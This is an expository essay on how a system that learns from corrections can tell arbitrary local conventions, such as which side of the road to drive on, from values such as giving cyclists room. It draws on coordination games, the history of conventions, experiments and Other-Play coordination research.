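# Learning local conventions from corrections without mistaking them for universal values

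## What separates a convention from a value, and why does it matter to a learner?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another pattern would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. A value is a preference about outcomes or conduct that a person holds regardless of what others do, such as not wanting to injure a cyclist. Machines that act among people need to learn both, and they learn a good deal from corrections, which are feedback that an action was wrong or should be replaced by another. A correction may be a spoken remark, an edit, a hand on the steering wheel or a fine. The person giving it seldom says whether it reflects a convention or a value.

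Suppose a company trains a driving system in a country where traffic keeps right. A supervisor rides along and corrects it twice. When the car drifts over the centre line on a quiet road, she says "keep right". When it squeezes past a bicycle, she says "leave more room when you pass a cyclist". She says both in the same voice, on the same roads, and the system obeys both from then on. The company then ships the car to a country where traffic keeps left. Keeping right there is likely to cause a head-on collision, but cyclists still need just as much room.

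The two rules also jointly determine which way the car should steer. On a right-driving road, the cyclist usually rides near the right-hand kerb, so the car makes room by moving left. On a left-driving road, the same movement takes the car into the cyclist. A system that had stored the cyclist correction as "move left near bicycles" would still move left there, defeating the correction's purpose of giving the cyclist room.

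Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use self-driving cars as an opening example in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda for machines that cooperate with people and with one another. They say a car would benefit from understanding local driving conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and they list other drivers' goals and beliefs separately. This division is sensible, but a learner that has only corrections must find it for itself.

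### The game behind "keep right"

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the theory's simplest model of a convention, a game with two players and two options, and applies it to two drivers who approach each other and each pick a side of the road. If their choices match, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If not, each gets 0. The first number in each cell of the table is driver A's payoff.

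| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching or fitting what the others do, and more than one way of doing so is stable. A pattern is stable, or an equilibrium, if no one gains by departing from it alone. If both drivers keep right and one switches, that driver's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same holds if both keep left. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by changing sides.

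Nothing in the table favours right over left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses an identical game in which two friends must pick the same restaurant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to work out by reasoning alone which equilibrium rational players should choose, and for this game their theory has both players choose at random. Two drivers who did that would match half the time. So a learner could know exactly what every driver wants and still be unable to deduce which side of the road to drive on. It has to find out what people there do, which depends on how the local convention happened to form.

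### Lewis's definition and how much of it to keep

Most later work on conventions starts from the philosopher David Lewis's analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. On his account, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the five conditions below hold and it is common knowledge that they do. Something is common knowledge if, roughly, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

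1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants all to conform, so long as no more than one person fails to.
5. Some rival regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been conforming to it instead.

Lewis's final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", so the convention still exists if a few people drive on the wrong side. Condition 4 is stronger than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, I do best by keeping right when you keep right, but condition 4 also requires that I want you to keep right. Condition 5 covers arbitrariness, the degree to which a different solution to the same problem could have arisen and worked as well. Watching traffic could confirm condition 1 but very little else on the list,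 since the other conditions concern what people expect and what they would want in circumstances that have not occurred.

Critics have challenged almost every part of this account. Some deny that a convention must solve a coordination problem in Lewis's sense. The economist Robert Sugden offers property as a counterexample. When two people want the same thing and fighting over it is costly, the rule is that whoever already holds it keeps it. Such a rule can sustain itself, but it fails condition 4, because each party would rather the other always gave way. Rules about who goes first at a junction plausibly work the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf in effect drop condition 4 and keep most of the rest.

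Common knowledge also seems unnecessary, at least for a convention that already exists. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, that an established convention will continue if each person expects the others to follow it and wants to follow it if they do. Drivers on a motorway, for example, don't need to work out what other drivers know about what others know.

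The dispute over arbitrariness matters more to a learner. Seumas Miller doubts that a convention needs an alternative. Tyler Burge accepts that it does, but denies that the people who follow it need to know of one. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with about as much effort. Burge's version seems the right one to keep because it allows for a supervisor who sincerely believes that a local habit is the only proper way to drive. That supervisor's opinion is poor evidence of whether the habit is a convention. In *Social Norms*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Young (2007) similarly observes that rules that last a long time may come to look right and necessary,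 even though chance produced them.

A convention is one of several possible equilibria of a coordination game, and people follow it because they expect others to. "Coordination" here has to include fitting in with others as well as copying them.

### Preferences that depend on other people

Bicchieri calls a preference for an action conditional if a person holds it only when enough others act the same way or expect that person to. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), a chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, she describes driving in England. She has seen people there keep left and expects them to continue, so she keeps left too because she wants to avoid an accident.

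The payoff table shows how the better side to drive on depends on what other drivers do. Let *p* be the share of oncoming drivers who keep right. Keeping right then has an average payoff of *p* and keeping left has an average payoff of 1 − *p*, so right is the better choice when *p* is above one half and left when it is below. A driver who goes from France to England still wants to avoid a collision, and only *p* changes. The same was true in Sweden when the government moved traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. The switch went smoothly, and Bicchieri's explanation is that nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right.

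Although the choice of side is arbitrary, "keep right" does have a value behind it, which is avoiding collisions. Young writes that where the norm is to drive on the left, one does so to avoid accidents. A learner that discards everything connected with "keep right" when it arrives in a left-driving country discards too much. It should keep the supervisor's reason for caring which side the car was on.

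The preference for giving cyclists room is different if the supervisor holds it as a value, because she would want the gap even if every other driver passed closely. But not everything people do regardless of others is a moral matter. People put up umbrellas in the rain whether or not their neighbours do, and Bicchieri calls such a shared habit a custom. Moral rules are also independent of what others do, in principle. Bicchieri concedes that this independence can fail under extreme conditions, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and SS officers on how fragile such principles can be. The claim of independence is therefore best read as applying to ordinary life.

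Many rules fall between a pure convention and a value. A social norm is a rule people follow because others follow it and, they believe, expect them to, often disapproving of anyone who does not. Under Bicchieri's conditions in *The Rules We Live By*, a person knows that the rule exists and applies to the situation. She prefers to follow it on condition that she believes enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough others expect her to follow it (a normative expectation), in some cases with the threat of a penalty. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough people have this conditional preference, even when few are acting on it.

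A line of cars waiting at an intersection shows how a social norm differs from a convention. Each driver would most like to push in while everyone else waits. Next best is that everyone waits, then that everyone pushes in, and worst is to wait while others push in. Pushing in is therefore better whatever the others do, so everyone waiting is not an equilibrium. A norm against queue-jumping changes this ranking for drivers who accept it, as long as their expectations of others hold. They now most prefer that everyone waits, though they will still push in if the others do. The norm has turned a conflict of interest into a coordination game with two equilibria, everyone waiting and everyone pushing in. A convention such as keeping right involves no such conflict to begin with, because nobody is tempted to be the only driver on the left.

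Real traffic rules blur the boundary between convention and value. A driver on the wrong side of the road endangers other people, who respond with blame as well as alarm. Bicchieri expects conventions to become full social norms when a breach harms third parties in this way. Young thinks there are so many gradations that he uses "norm" for the whole range. A learner therefore cannot conclude from an angry correction that a value is at stake, because a supervisor may shout as loudly about the centre line as about the bicycle.

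The prevalence of a practice is not much better evidence of whether people endorse it. *Diagnosing Norms* reports survey figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Sudan in 2006, 89.3 per cent had undergone it and 23.7 per cent supported it; in Burkina Faso the figures were 72.5 and 11.1 per cent. In Chad in 2004 they were close, at 44.9 and 49.4 per cent. The surveys covered women's own attitudes but not what they thought others expected, so the figures cannot explain why the gap is so wide in some countries. They do show that a practice can be almost universal where most of the women surveyed do not support it.

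Accounts of social norms also disagree about whether people must personally endorse a norm for it to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues in which a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group personally holds the matching attitude and a significant proportion knows this. Bicchieri's account allows for a norm that nearly everyone privately dislikes. Hers is the safer assumption for someone learning from corrections, because the person issuing a correction may be enforcing a rule she would gladly drop if others did. On Bicchieri's view, how a rule is classified depends on people's reasons for following it, never on the rule alone. For example, one supervisor might insist on leaving room for cyclists out of concern for them, while another insists on it because local drivers do it and would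 think badly of a car that did not.

### Arbitrary and local are different things

A rule's arbitrariness is separate from its scope. A rule is arbitrary if another solution would have served as well, and its scope is the set of people, places and situations to which it applies. Equating conventions with local rules and values with universal ones confuses these two properties. Driving has examples of every combination.

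| | Local scope | Worldwide or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary** | Which side of the road to drive on | Red for stop |
| **Not arbitrary** | A yielding custom suited to local roads | Not hitting pedestrians |

Red for stop is the easiest convention to misjudge, because another colour would have worked, yet a car that crosses a border should still stop at red. A yielding custom can be misjudged in the opposite way. In a mountain district, for example, drivers going downhill might pull over for those climbing, because a loaded lorry has trouble restarting on a steep slope. A visitor from the plains who has never met the rule may take it for a quaint habit, but its reason would hold on any similar road, and the opposite rule would work worse. A learner that judged by geographical spread would class red for stop as a value and the mountain custom as a mere convention, like which side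 of the road to drive on.

Scope depends on the situation as well as the territory. In Bicchieri's definition, a norm belongs to a particular population and a particular class of situations. Even within one country, the rules people think fair for allocating donated organs differ from those for allocating university places. The mountain custom likewise stops applying where the road levels out, perhaps a few kilometres from where the learner picked it up. Arbitrariness comes in degrees, so the rows of the table describe the ends of a scale.

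### Two ways to get it wrong

Overgeneralisation is applying a local rule to places or people where it does not hold. If the car keeps driving on the right after moving to a country that drives on the left, it will meet oncoming traffic head-on. Undergeneralisation is treating a rule that holds widely as a local habit and dropping it elsewhere. If the car treats the correction about cyclists as a custom of its old country, it will pass the next cyclist too closely and may eventually hit one.

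The errors differ in how soon anyone would notice them. Driving on the wrong side produces horns and swerving within minutes. Most close passes end without contact, so a car could keep making them for months while its record looked clean. This delay is some reason to worry more about undergeneralisation than seems necessary at first, when it looks like the less dramatic error.

A system that treats every correction the same way will make one of two mistakes. If it applies them all everywhere, it will keep the cyclist rule but drive on the right in Britain. If it discards them all at the border, it will drive on the left once it has watched the traffic, but it will have to relearn the cyclist rule, putting cyclists at risk in the meantime.

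## How do conventions form, last and come to differ between regions?

Lewis's definition describes a convention that already exists, but doesn't explain how a crowd of strangers, each wanting only to match the others, settles on one option. *Convention for One Thought* notes that much later work looks for the answer in learning and cultural evolution. The economist H. Peyton Young developed one of the leading models from 1993 onwards. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, assumes that people know only their own experience and a sample of what others have done. They usually do whatever works best given that information, but occasionally do something else out of inattention, curiosity or an odd belief. They don't plan ahead or try to steer the group.

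### From scattered choices to a convention

In one version of the model, each round runs as follows.

1. Two people meet and have to choose an action.
2. Each looks at a random sample of what people did in recent rounds.
3. Each usually picks the best response, which is the action with the highest average payoff against that sample. With a small probability, each picks at random instead.
4. Their choices enter the record and the oldest choices drop out of it.

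Where a road has no rule, as in Paris in 1827, when Edward Planta wrote that the coachmen had no established side, carters can settle on a side by copying what they remember others doing. A carter who remembers that the other cart kept right in three of five recent encounters keeps right himself. Carters who later remember meeting him are then slightly more likely to keep right. A chance run of encounters on one side can grow in this way until every recent encounter was on that side, after which carters use the other side only by mistake. If the same carters started again, they might well settle on the left.

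Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but many conventions have a better or worse alternative. Suppose that two people who both choose option A get 1 point each, two who both choose option B get 1.5 each, and two who choose differently get nothing. If *q* is the share of people who choose B, then choosing B gives 1.5*q* points on average and choosing A gives 1 − *q*, so B is the better choice when *q* is above the tipping threshold of 0.4. A population where most people choose A tips to B once more than 40 per cent choose B, while a population where most choose B tips to A only once more than 60 per cent choose A.

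An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up at that equilibrium. Here A's basin is every starting point with fewer than 40 per cent on B, and B's basin is everything above that. A population that starts in A's basin gets stuck with A, the worse option, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch to B.

### How errors select a convention

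Without errors, a population would stay permanently at whichever convention it reached. If enough people err at the same time, it can switch to another. Suppose 11 people each respond to what the whole group did in the last round, and each chooses the wrong option one time in ten. The group switches from convention A to convention B only if at least five people err in the same round, which happens about once in 360 rounds. Switching back requires at least seven errors, which happens about once in 44,000 rounds. So over a very long period, the group spends about 99 per cent of its time at B.

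If errors become ten times rarer, B's share of the time rises above 99.99 per cent. B is therefore stochastically stable, meaning that the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the error rate shrinks towards zero. B is also risk dominant, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff (0.75, against 0.5 for A) for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to play either option. In symmetric games with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin.

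Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) reached the same selection rule at about the same time in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. In their model, options spread or shrink according to how well they are currently doing, and random "mutations" keep disturbing the process. In the long run, these mutations eliminate most equilibria, and in games like this one the risk-dominant equilibrium survives.

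The convention a population settles on need not be the one that is best for everyone. Young gives the example of two goods that can serve as money or as jewellery. A good is useful as money only if the other person uses it too, but it has value as jewellery either way. Say that good 1 is worth 5 as money and 1 as jewellery, and good 2 is worth 2 and 3. Everyone would be better off using good 1, which is worth 6 in total rather than 5. But someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to use either good would expect 3.5 from good 1 and 4 from good 2, so the population settles on good 2. An option that keeps more of its value when coordination fails therefore has an advantage, even over one that would be better for everyone.

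These results assume that people err at the same rate under either convention. If people experiment more under B than under A, counting the errors needed to leave each is no longer enough to predict which will prevail in the long run. The group of 11 would also take about 23 million rounds to leave A at an error rate of one in a hundred, so the convention a traveller meets today may depend much more on where the population started than on where it would end up.

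### Neighbours and borders

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the waiting time falls sharply if people deal mainly with their neighbours. Suppose 100 people are in a circle, each dealing only with the person on either side, and the payoffs are still 1 and 1.5. Anyone with one neighbour on each option does better with B. If everyone is at A and two adjacent people try B by mistake, each has a neighbour on B, so both stick with it, and the people on either side of them switch. The group on B grows by two people a round until it fills the circle. If everybody dealt with everybody, the same change would take 41 simultaneous errors. Two adjacent people who try A in a circle of B players switch back to B.

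*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* distinguishes between two kinds of large population. Where anyone may meet anyone, the outcome depends largely on history, but where people meet few others, it may depend on the pull towards the risk-dominant option. If the two options are equally good, as with sides of the road, neither is risk-dominant. A person at the border between an area that keeps left and one that keeps right does equally well either way, so the two conventions can coexist for a long time.

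Neighbouring regions can also keep different norms because their circumstances differ a little. *The Emergence of Local Norms in Networks* (Burke, Fournier and Prasad, 2006) simulates doctors choosing between drugs and surgery. Drugs suit older patients better and surgery suits younger ones, but each doctor is also influenced by what neighbouring doctors do. If one region has more old patients and the next has more young ones, each tends to settle on the treatment that suits its typical patient, and doctors then give it to the untypical ones too. Two identical patients then get different treatment on either side of the border. A doctor in the region with more old patients might correct an assistant with "drugs, not surgery" for a young patient whom surgery would have suited better, because the correction reflects the region's typical patient more than this one.

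### Driving sides in Europe

Young lists five features that norms tend to show, whatever holds them in place.

- **Persistence:** norms last a long time and respond slowly when costs and benefits change.
- **Tipping:** when a norm does change, it changes quickly once enough people have moved.
- **Punctuated equilibrium:** the historical record therefore consists of long quiet periods and short bursts of change.
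- **Compression:** people's choices vary less than their circumstances and tastes would lead one to expect.
- **Local conformity and global diversity:** people within a community behave alike, while similar communities behave differently.

*The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) uses the spread of driving rules across Europe as an example of conventions that grow out of accumulated precedent. In Italy, these rules differed over short distances. From 1901 each province could set its own, and Brescia and Como kept right while nearby Verona and Varese kept left, as did the cities of Milan, Turin and Florence. In 1923 Mussolini ordered a gradual move to the right everywhere.

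It is often unclear why a region drives on the left or the right. Scholars who looked for documents to support the popular story that Napoleon brought right-hand traffic to the countries he conquered found none. Piatecki, in *Pourquoi conduit-on à droite ?* ("Why do we drive on the right?"), argues that people originally kept left and that changes in roads and vehicles led them to switch. He thinks this is more likely than the rival account, in which French revolutionaries wanted to break with old customs. If he is right, the choice of side was less arbitrary when it was made than it is now, because the rule has outlasted the vehicles that favoured one side.

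Contact across borders seems to have led countries to drive on the same side of the road as their neighbours, since drivers otherwise have to switch sides at every crossing. In 1919, 104 of the world's territories drove on the left and 104 on the right. By 1986, 34 of the left-driving territories had switched to the right. The four European countries that still drive on the left, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Cyprus and Malta, are all islands.

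The changes were mostly abrupt, but they did not happen in the way the model describes. Governments moved everyone at once. No country's drivers drifted to the other side through accumulated mistakes, because a mistake on a road can kill. Austria at first switched region by region, starting with Vorarlberg in 1921, until Hitler ordered the rest to switch overnight in 1938. The news site The Local describes the result as chaotic, with drivers unable to see the street signs and trams unable to change sides, and says the shift took several months.

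Sweden prepared carefully for its 1967 switch to driving on the right. The country had driven on the left since about 1734, although its land neighbours drove on the right and more than 90 per cent of Swedes had cars built for right-hand traffic. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent voted to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and a four-year education programme followed. On the day of the switch, the few vehicles allowed on the roads had to stop at 4.50 a.m., cross to the right, and wait until 5.00 before driving on. There were 125 reported accidents the following Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Drivers were probably being unusually careful, since accident rates had returned to their old level by 1969.

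Opinion may have softened in the twelve years after the referendum, but even a driver who still resented the change had every reason to keep right that morning. Someone watching the traffic would have seen almost everyone drive on the left on Saturday and on the right on Monday, and could not have guessed the vote from either day. Similarly, neither the driving supervisor's instruction to "keep right" nor the fact that everyone around her does so shows whether she would mind if her right-driving country switched sides.

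Governments cannot always change a norm by decree. According to Young, French authorities tried nine times in the nineteenth century to enforce a ban on duelling and failed each time, since a gentleman who refused a challenge still lost his honour. Imperial edicts against foot binding in China also failed. Reformers later got families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and the practice almost disappeared within a generation. Much like the Swedish switch, the pledges worked because they gave each family reason to expect that others would change at the same time.

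### Crop shares and hidden differences

Farm contracts show compression better than driving does, because driving offers only two options. In a share contract, a landlord and a tenant split the harvest in fixed proportions. Young and Mary Burke studied a survey of several thousand farms in Illinois and found that more than 98 per cent of the share contracts gave the landlord a half, two-fifths or one-third of the harvest. One would expect a wider range, because the right split ought to depend on the soil, on what the tenant could earn elsewhere and on how much risk each can bear.

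The splits also varied by region. In the north, landlord and tenant customarily took half each, while in the south the landlord usually took a third or two-fifths. In Tazewell County, in the north, nearly every contract was half and half, though the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst. Farms with the same soil in different parts of the state often had quite different contracts.

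To explain this, Young scores each possible contract by the landlord's rent plus a bonus for every neighbouring farm that uses the same split. The tenant must earn at least what other work would pay. Suppose that other work pays 55, and that two farms produce harvests worth 120 and 90. Without the bonus, the landlord of the richer farm would take half, leaving the tenant 60. The landlord of the poorer farm could take only a third, because half would leave the tenant 45 and two-fifths would leave 54. Now suppose each farm has four neighbours whose landlords all take a third, and each match adds 6 to the score. On the richer farm, taking a third scores 40 + 24 = 64, and taking half scores 60. Both landlords now take a third, although their harvests differ in value.

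The difference should show up in the tenants' incomes. In the example, the tenant on the richer farm now earns 80 instead of 60. In the Illinois data, tenants on better land do earn more. The data do not support the explanation that better land attracts better farmers, since those farms should then produce more than their soil predicts. Every shared cause is hard to rule out with a survey taken at one time, but an unseen economic factor would be unlikely to produce such round fractions. The customs are not purely accidental either, since the model predicts that regional customs will follow average soil quality, and northern land is better on average.

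Compression is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer people's preferences from their behavior. A program trained on Tazewell contracts, and corrected each time it proposed anything but half, could infer that every landlord and tenant there thinks half is fair. Some of them probably do, but others may accept it because arguing for a different number isn't worth the trouble. A thousand more corrections from the same county wouldn't tell the two groups apart, because custom has removed the variation that would have distinguished them.

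### Conventions made in the laboratory

Each region's history happens only once, but experimenters can start many groups from scratch. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) showed pairs of people a picture of a face and asked both partners to name it at the same moment. As Young describes the design, partners were rewarded if they gave the same name and penalized slightly if they didn't. Groups of 24 to 96 people played 25 rounds. They had no list of names to choose from and knew nothing about the group except what their own partners had said.

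The pattern of contacts determined whether one convention or several emerged. In some groups, people sat on a ring and met only their four nearest neighbours. In a typical run, five names each became common along a different stretch of the ring, with competing names at the borders. In other groups, anyone could meet anyone. These groups had more failures at the start, but one name was dominant by round 10 and was the only one left by round 24. Nobody had a prior reason to prefer any name, so the regional differences came entirely from chance and from who met whom.

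Edoardo Gallo's bargaining experiment (2014) shows similar groups reaching different norms even when money is at stake. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. Each side named a demand, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 17. Young counts a norm as established when at least five of the six buyers demand the same amount for four rounds in a row. This happened in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, and the buyers' customary share ranged from 9 units to 14. Buyers who could learn from four neighbours demanded about 10 per cent more than buyers in a star-shaped network, where most could learn from only one. Theory predicts this gap, because one or two unusual deals can lower the demands of someone who has seen only a couple. An observer who met only the group that took 9 might think its members were modest, when they had poor information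 or an unlucky start.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how a minority could overturn an established name. They let ten online groups, totalling 194 people, settle on a name and then added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates changed the group's choice when they made up about a quarter or more of the group, but failed when there were fewer of them. That is well below the 50 per cent threshold for two equally good options. One reason is that the confederates never gave in, while everyone else responded to their last few partners, who by chance were sometimes mostly confederates.

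Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a version of the naming game with language models in place of people. Populations of 24 model agents, each seeing only its own recent encounters, settled on shared names without central direction. Some names won far more often than others, even when a single agent without a history showed no preference among them. Committed minorities could overturn the result here too. Interaction can amplify a tendency too faint to find in any individual, so the choice among equally attractive options is not necessarily random. Agents deployed together could also develop local habits that nobody taught them.

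People do not form conventions for every coordination problem. Drivers keep strictly to one side, but pedestrians often just dodge one another. In *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone describe an experiment that helps explain the difference. Two players steered towards two unequal rewards, and neither got a bonus if both went for the same one. Players who could see each other move mostly adjusted as they went when the rewards were 1 and 2 cents, but formed more stable arrangements, such as taking turns, when the rewards were 1 and 4 cents. A strict rule may therefore reflect how much people would lose in a clash, without showing whether anyone cares which solution they use.

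### Payoff or tradition?

Young's model assumes that people follow a norm because they benefit from it, counting the approval of others and the ease of fitting in as benefits. A field study published in 2025 found a norm for which this seems not to hold. ASU News' *New research* reports on 20 months that the anthropologist Minhua Yan spent with the Derung, a farming community in south-western China. Derung households farm land together and split the harvest equally between households, even if one sent two workers and another sent one. In 2015, a new road tunnel brought paid work and made each worker's time more valuable, so Yan expected the community to start dividing the harvest by worker.

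It did not. In interviews, hypothetical cases and a bargaining game, villagers indicated that they would prefer to divide by worker. They also knew that others would prefer it and that nobody would think badly of them for doing so. One explained that "we do what we have always been doing". Yan and her colleagues Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd concluded that villagers kept the norm because they wanted to follow tradition.

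Young could accommodate this by counting the comfort of tradition as a payoff, and Young's survey already includes a version of the model in which people often repeat their last action out of inertia. But if any motive can count as a payoff, the model explains less about why people conform. The study concerns one norm in one community, and a few more years of paid work might change that norm. For now, a villager there could correct a newcomer's division of the harvest without believing in the rule, gaining from it or fearing anyone's disapproval.

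### Why stability does not reveal the kind of rule

Young's theory suggests that a learner can't reliably tell conventions from values by how stable they are or how suddenly they change. He applies it to everything from fine points of etiquette to strong conceptions of moral duty, because it requires only that people want to follow a rule more when they expect others to. Attitudes to homosexuality, which many people regard as a moral matter, changed radically within a few decades, and he cites them as an example of the same pattern of stability and sudden change. A rule might last because it arose by accident and nobody can change it alone, because it works better than its rivals, or because people would insist on it whatever others did.

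A rule that looks fair can arise without anyone valuing fairness. Young models landlords and tenants, or any principals and agents, choosing among three contracts. One pays the principal 5 and the agent 1, another pays each 3, and the third pays the principal 1 and the agent 5. If the two sides name different contracts, both get nothing. All three contracts are equilibria, but the unequal ones are easier to upset. An agent who gets 1 will switch to the equal contract once more than a quarter of principals offer it, and to the one that pays 5 once more than a sixth offer that. Upsetting the equal contract requires more than three-eighths of one side to switch to the contract that favours the other. Random errors therefore lead to the equal contract in the long run, though everyone in the model is selfish. Equal splits could be common in many unconnected societies for this reason alone.

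Watching what people do when nobody can punish them doesn't help much either in telling conventions from values. Young points out that people absorb norms, and may feel bad about not tipping in a foreign city they will never visit again. A driver on an empty road at night might likewise keep right out of habit. If she meets a cyclist, she might give him room because she cares what happens to him. A car learning from her would see both behaviors persist equally without the threat of punishment.

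## How can we measure how arbitrary a convention is?

In *Measuring Conventionality*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2020) argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and proposes a way to quantify it. She contrasts driving on the right with calling a fork a fork. Both could have been otherwise, but a country that started again would have an even chance of ending up with the same driving rule, because there are only two sides of the road, while it would almost certainly end up with a different word for the fork.

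### How surprising is the outcome?

O'Connor's measure is the amount an observer learns, on average, from finding out which convention a population reached. If the outcome was never in doubt, the observer learns nothing, and the rule is not arbitrary at all. If many outcomes were equally likely, the observer learns a lot. Information theory calls this quantity Shannon entropy and measures it in bits:

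*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*. O'Connor usually takes it to be the size of that outcome's basin of attraction, the share of starting points that lead to it. In the game where two drivers each get a payoff of 1 if both choose left or both choose right, each basin covers half the starting points, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

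If matching on option B pays 50 while matching on A still pays 1, B becomes the better choice as soon as more than one person in 51 chooses it. A's basin shrinks to about 2 per cent, B's grows to about 98 per cent, and the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits. A small advantage lowers the entropy much less. When B paid 1.5, the basins were 40 and 60 per cent, and the entropy was 0.97 bits.

The score rises with the number of options and has no upper limit. Ten equally likely options, for example, give 3.3 bits. Only a score of 0 means that a practice is not conventional at all. O'Connor therefore expects almost every cultural trait, including plainly useful ones, to be at least slightly conventional.

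The probabilities can also come from records of what societies do. In a sample of 402 languages, 45 per cent use the order subject, object, verb, 42 per cent use the English order of subject, verb, object, and none use object, subject, verb. The entropy of word order in this sample is 1.57 bits, compared with 2.59 if all six possible orders were equally common. In data on 185 cultures, the entropy of which sex does a task is 0 for hunting large sea animals, which only men do, 0.52 for spinning, which is mostly women's work, and 0.99 for making leather goods.

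These numbers depend on how one models the situation, as O'Connor acknowledges. She also allows the probabilities to be the shares of time that a population spends at each convention, which describe what a visitor would find after a very long time. The error-prone group of 11 people described earlier, with payoffs of 1 and 1.5, spent about 99 per cent of its time at B, so the game scores less than 0.1 bits by this measure. It scored 0.97 bits by its basins, which describe where a new population would end up from a random start.

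Using records doesn't avoid the problem, because societies influence one another. In 1919 the world's territories were split evenly between driving on the left and driving on the right, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. By 1986 the split was 70 left to 138 right, which gives 0.92 bits, although driving on the right had not become any safer in itself.

A more basic difficulty is that a car trained in one country has data on only one outcome, while the calculation requires the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur there.

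### Three ways for a convention to be natural

O'Connor builds on *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts* (Simons and Zollman 2019), which treats conventions as more or less natural. The more natural a convention is, the less arbitrary it is. One convention can be more natural than another in three senses: it has a higher payoff, it is more likely to emerge, or it is more stable once people follow it. In the game where B's payoff is 50 times A's, B is more natural in all three senses. A population that had settled on A would abandon it if about 3 per cent of its members switched to B.

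The three senses can conflict. In Young's example of money and jewellery, the good that is better for everyone will prevail only if more than 57 per cent of people start out using it. The other good is therefore more likely to emerge and harder to replace.

Sometimes options differ only in how likely they are to become the convention. When asked where they would meet a stranger in New York with no way to communicate, surprisingly many people choose Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place and time would work as well if both people chose it. In *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, Gasparri (2023) discusses this case and argues that likelihood should be kept separate from the other two senses, payoff and stability. Payoff and stability can cause a pattern to become a convention, whereas its likelihood of becoming one is a result of such causes.

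A score of 0.14 bits on O'Connor's measure doesn't distinguish between a favoured option that works better and one that merely comes to mind first. The difference matters to anyone using the score to decide which rules will hold elsewhere. If the option works better, a car can reasonably predict it in other places, but if it only comes to mind first, people with a different upbringing may think of something else.

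### Relabelling the options

Researchers who train agents to cooperate use another test, which needs no probabilities. They swap the labels of the options throughout a game. If every payoff and consequence stays the same, the swap is a symmetry of the game, and the choice between those options is arbitrary.

The test grew out of a problem with self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Agents that learn together can settle on any convention that works, and agents from a separate training run may settle on a different one. Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without prior agreement or time to adapt.

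Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that agents could not rely on arbitrary choices. In their method, Other-Play, an agent still trains with a partner that uses the same strategy, but the program randomly relabels the partner's options. If the agent learns to keep right, its partner will keep left half the time, so the agent gains nothing by favouring a side.

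"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination first tests its method on a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, but two agents trained separately match only about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents pull the tenth lever and always match, because its payoff is unique and so no relabelling can swap it with another lever.

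A harder trial used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They try to build coloured stacks in ascending order, for a top score of 25, and can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. Exchanging the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffled them during training. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from other runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

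Shuffling the colours did not disrupt every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still worked after shuffling because the code treated all colours alike. Hu and colleagues also had to supply the symmetries themselves. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, later built known symmetries into the agent's neural network, which improved coordination even for agents that others had already trained.

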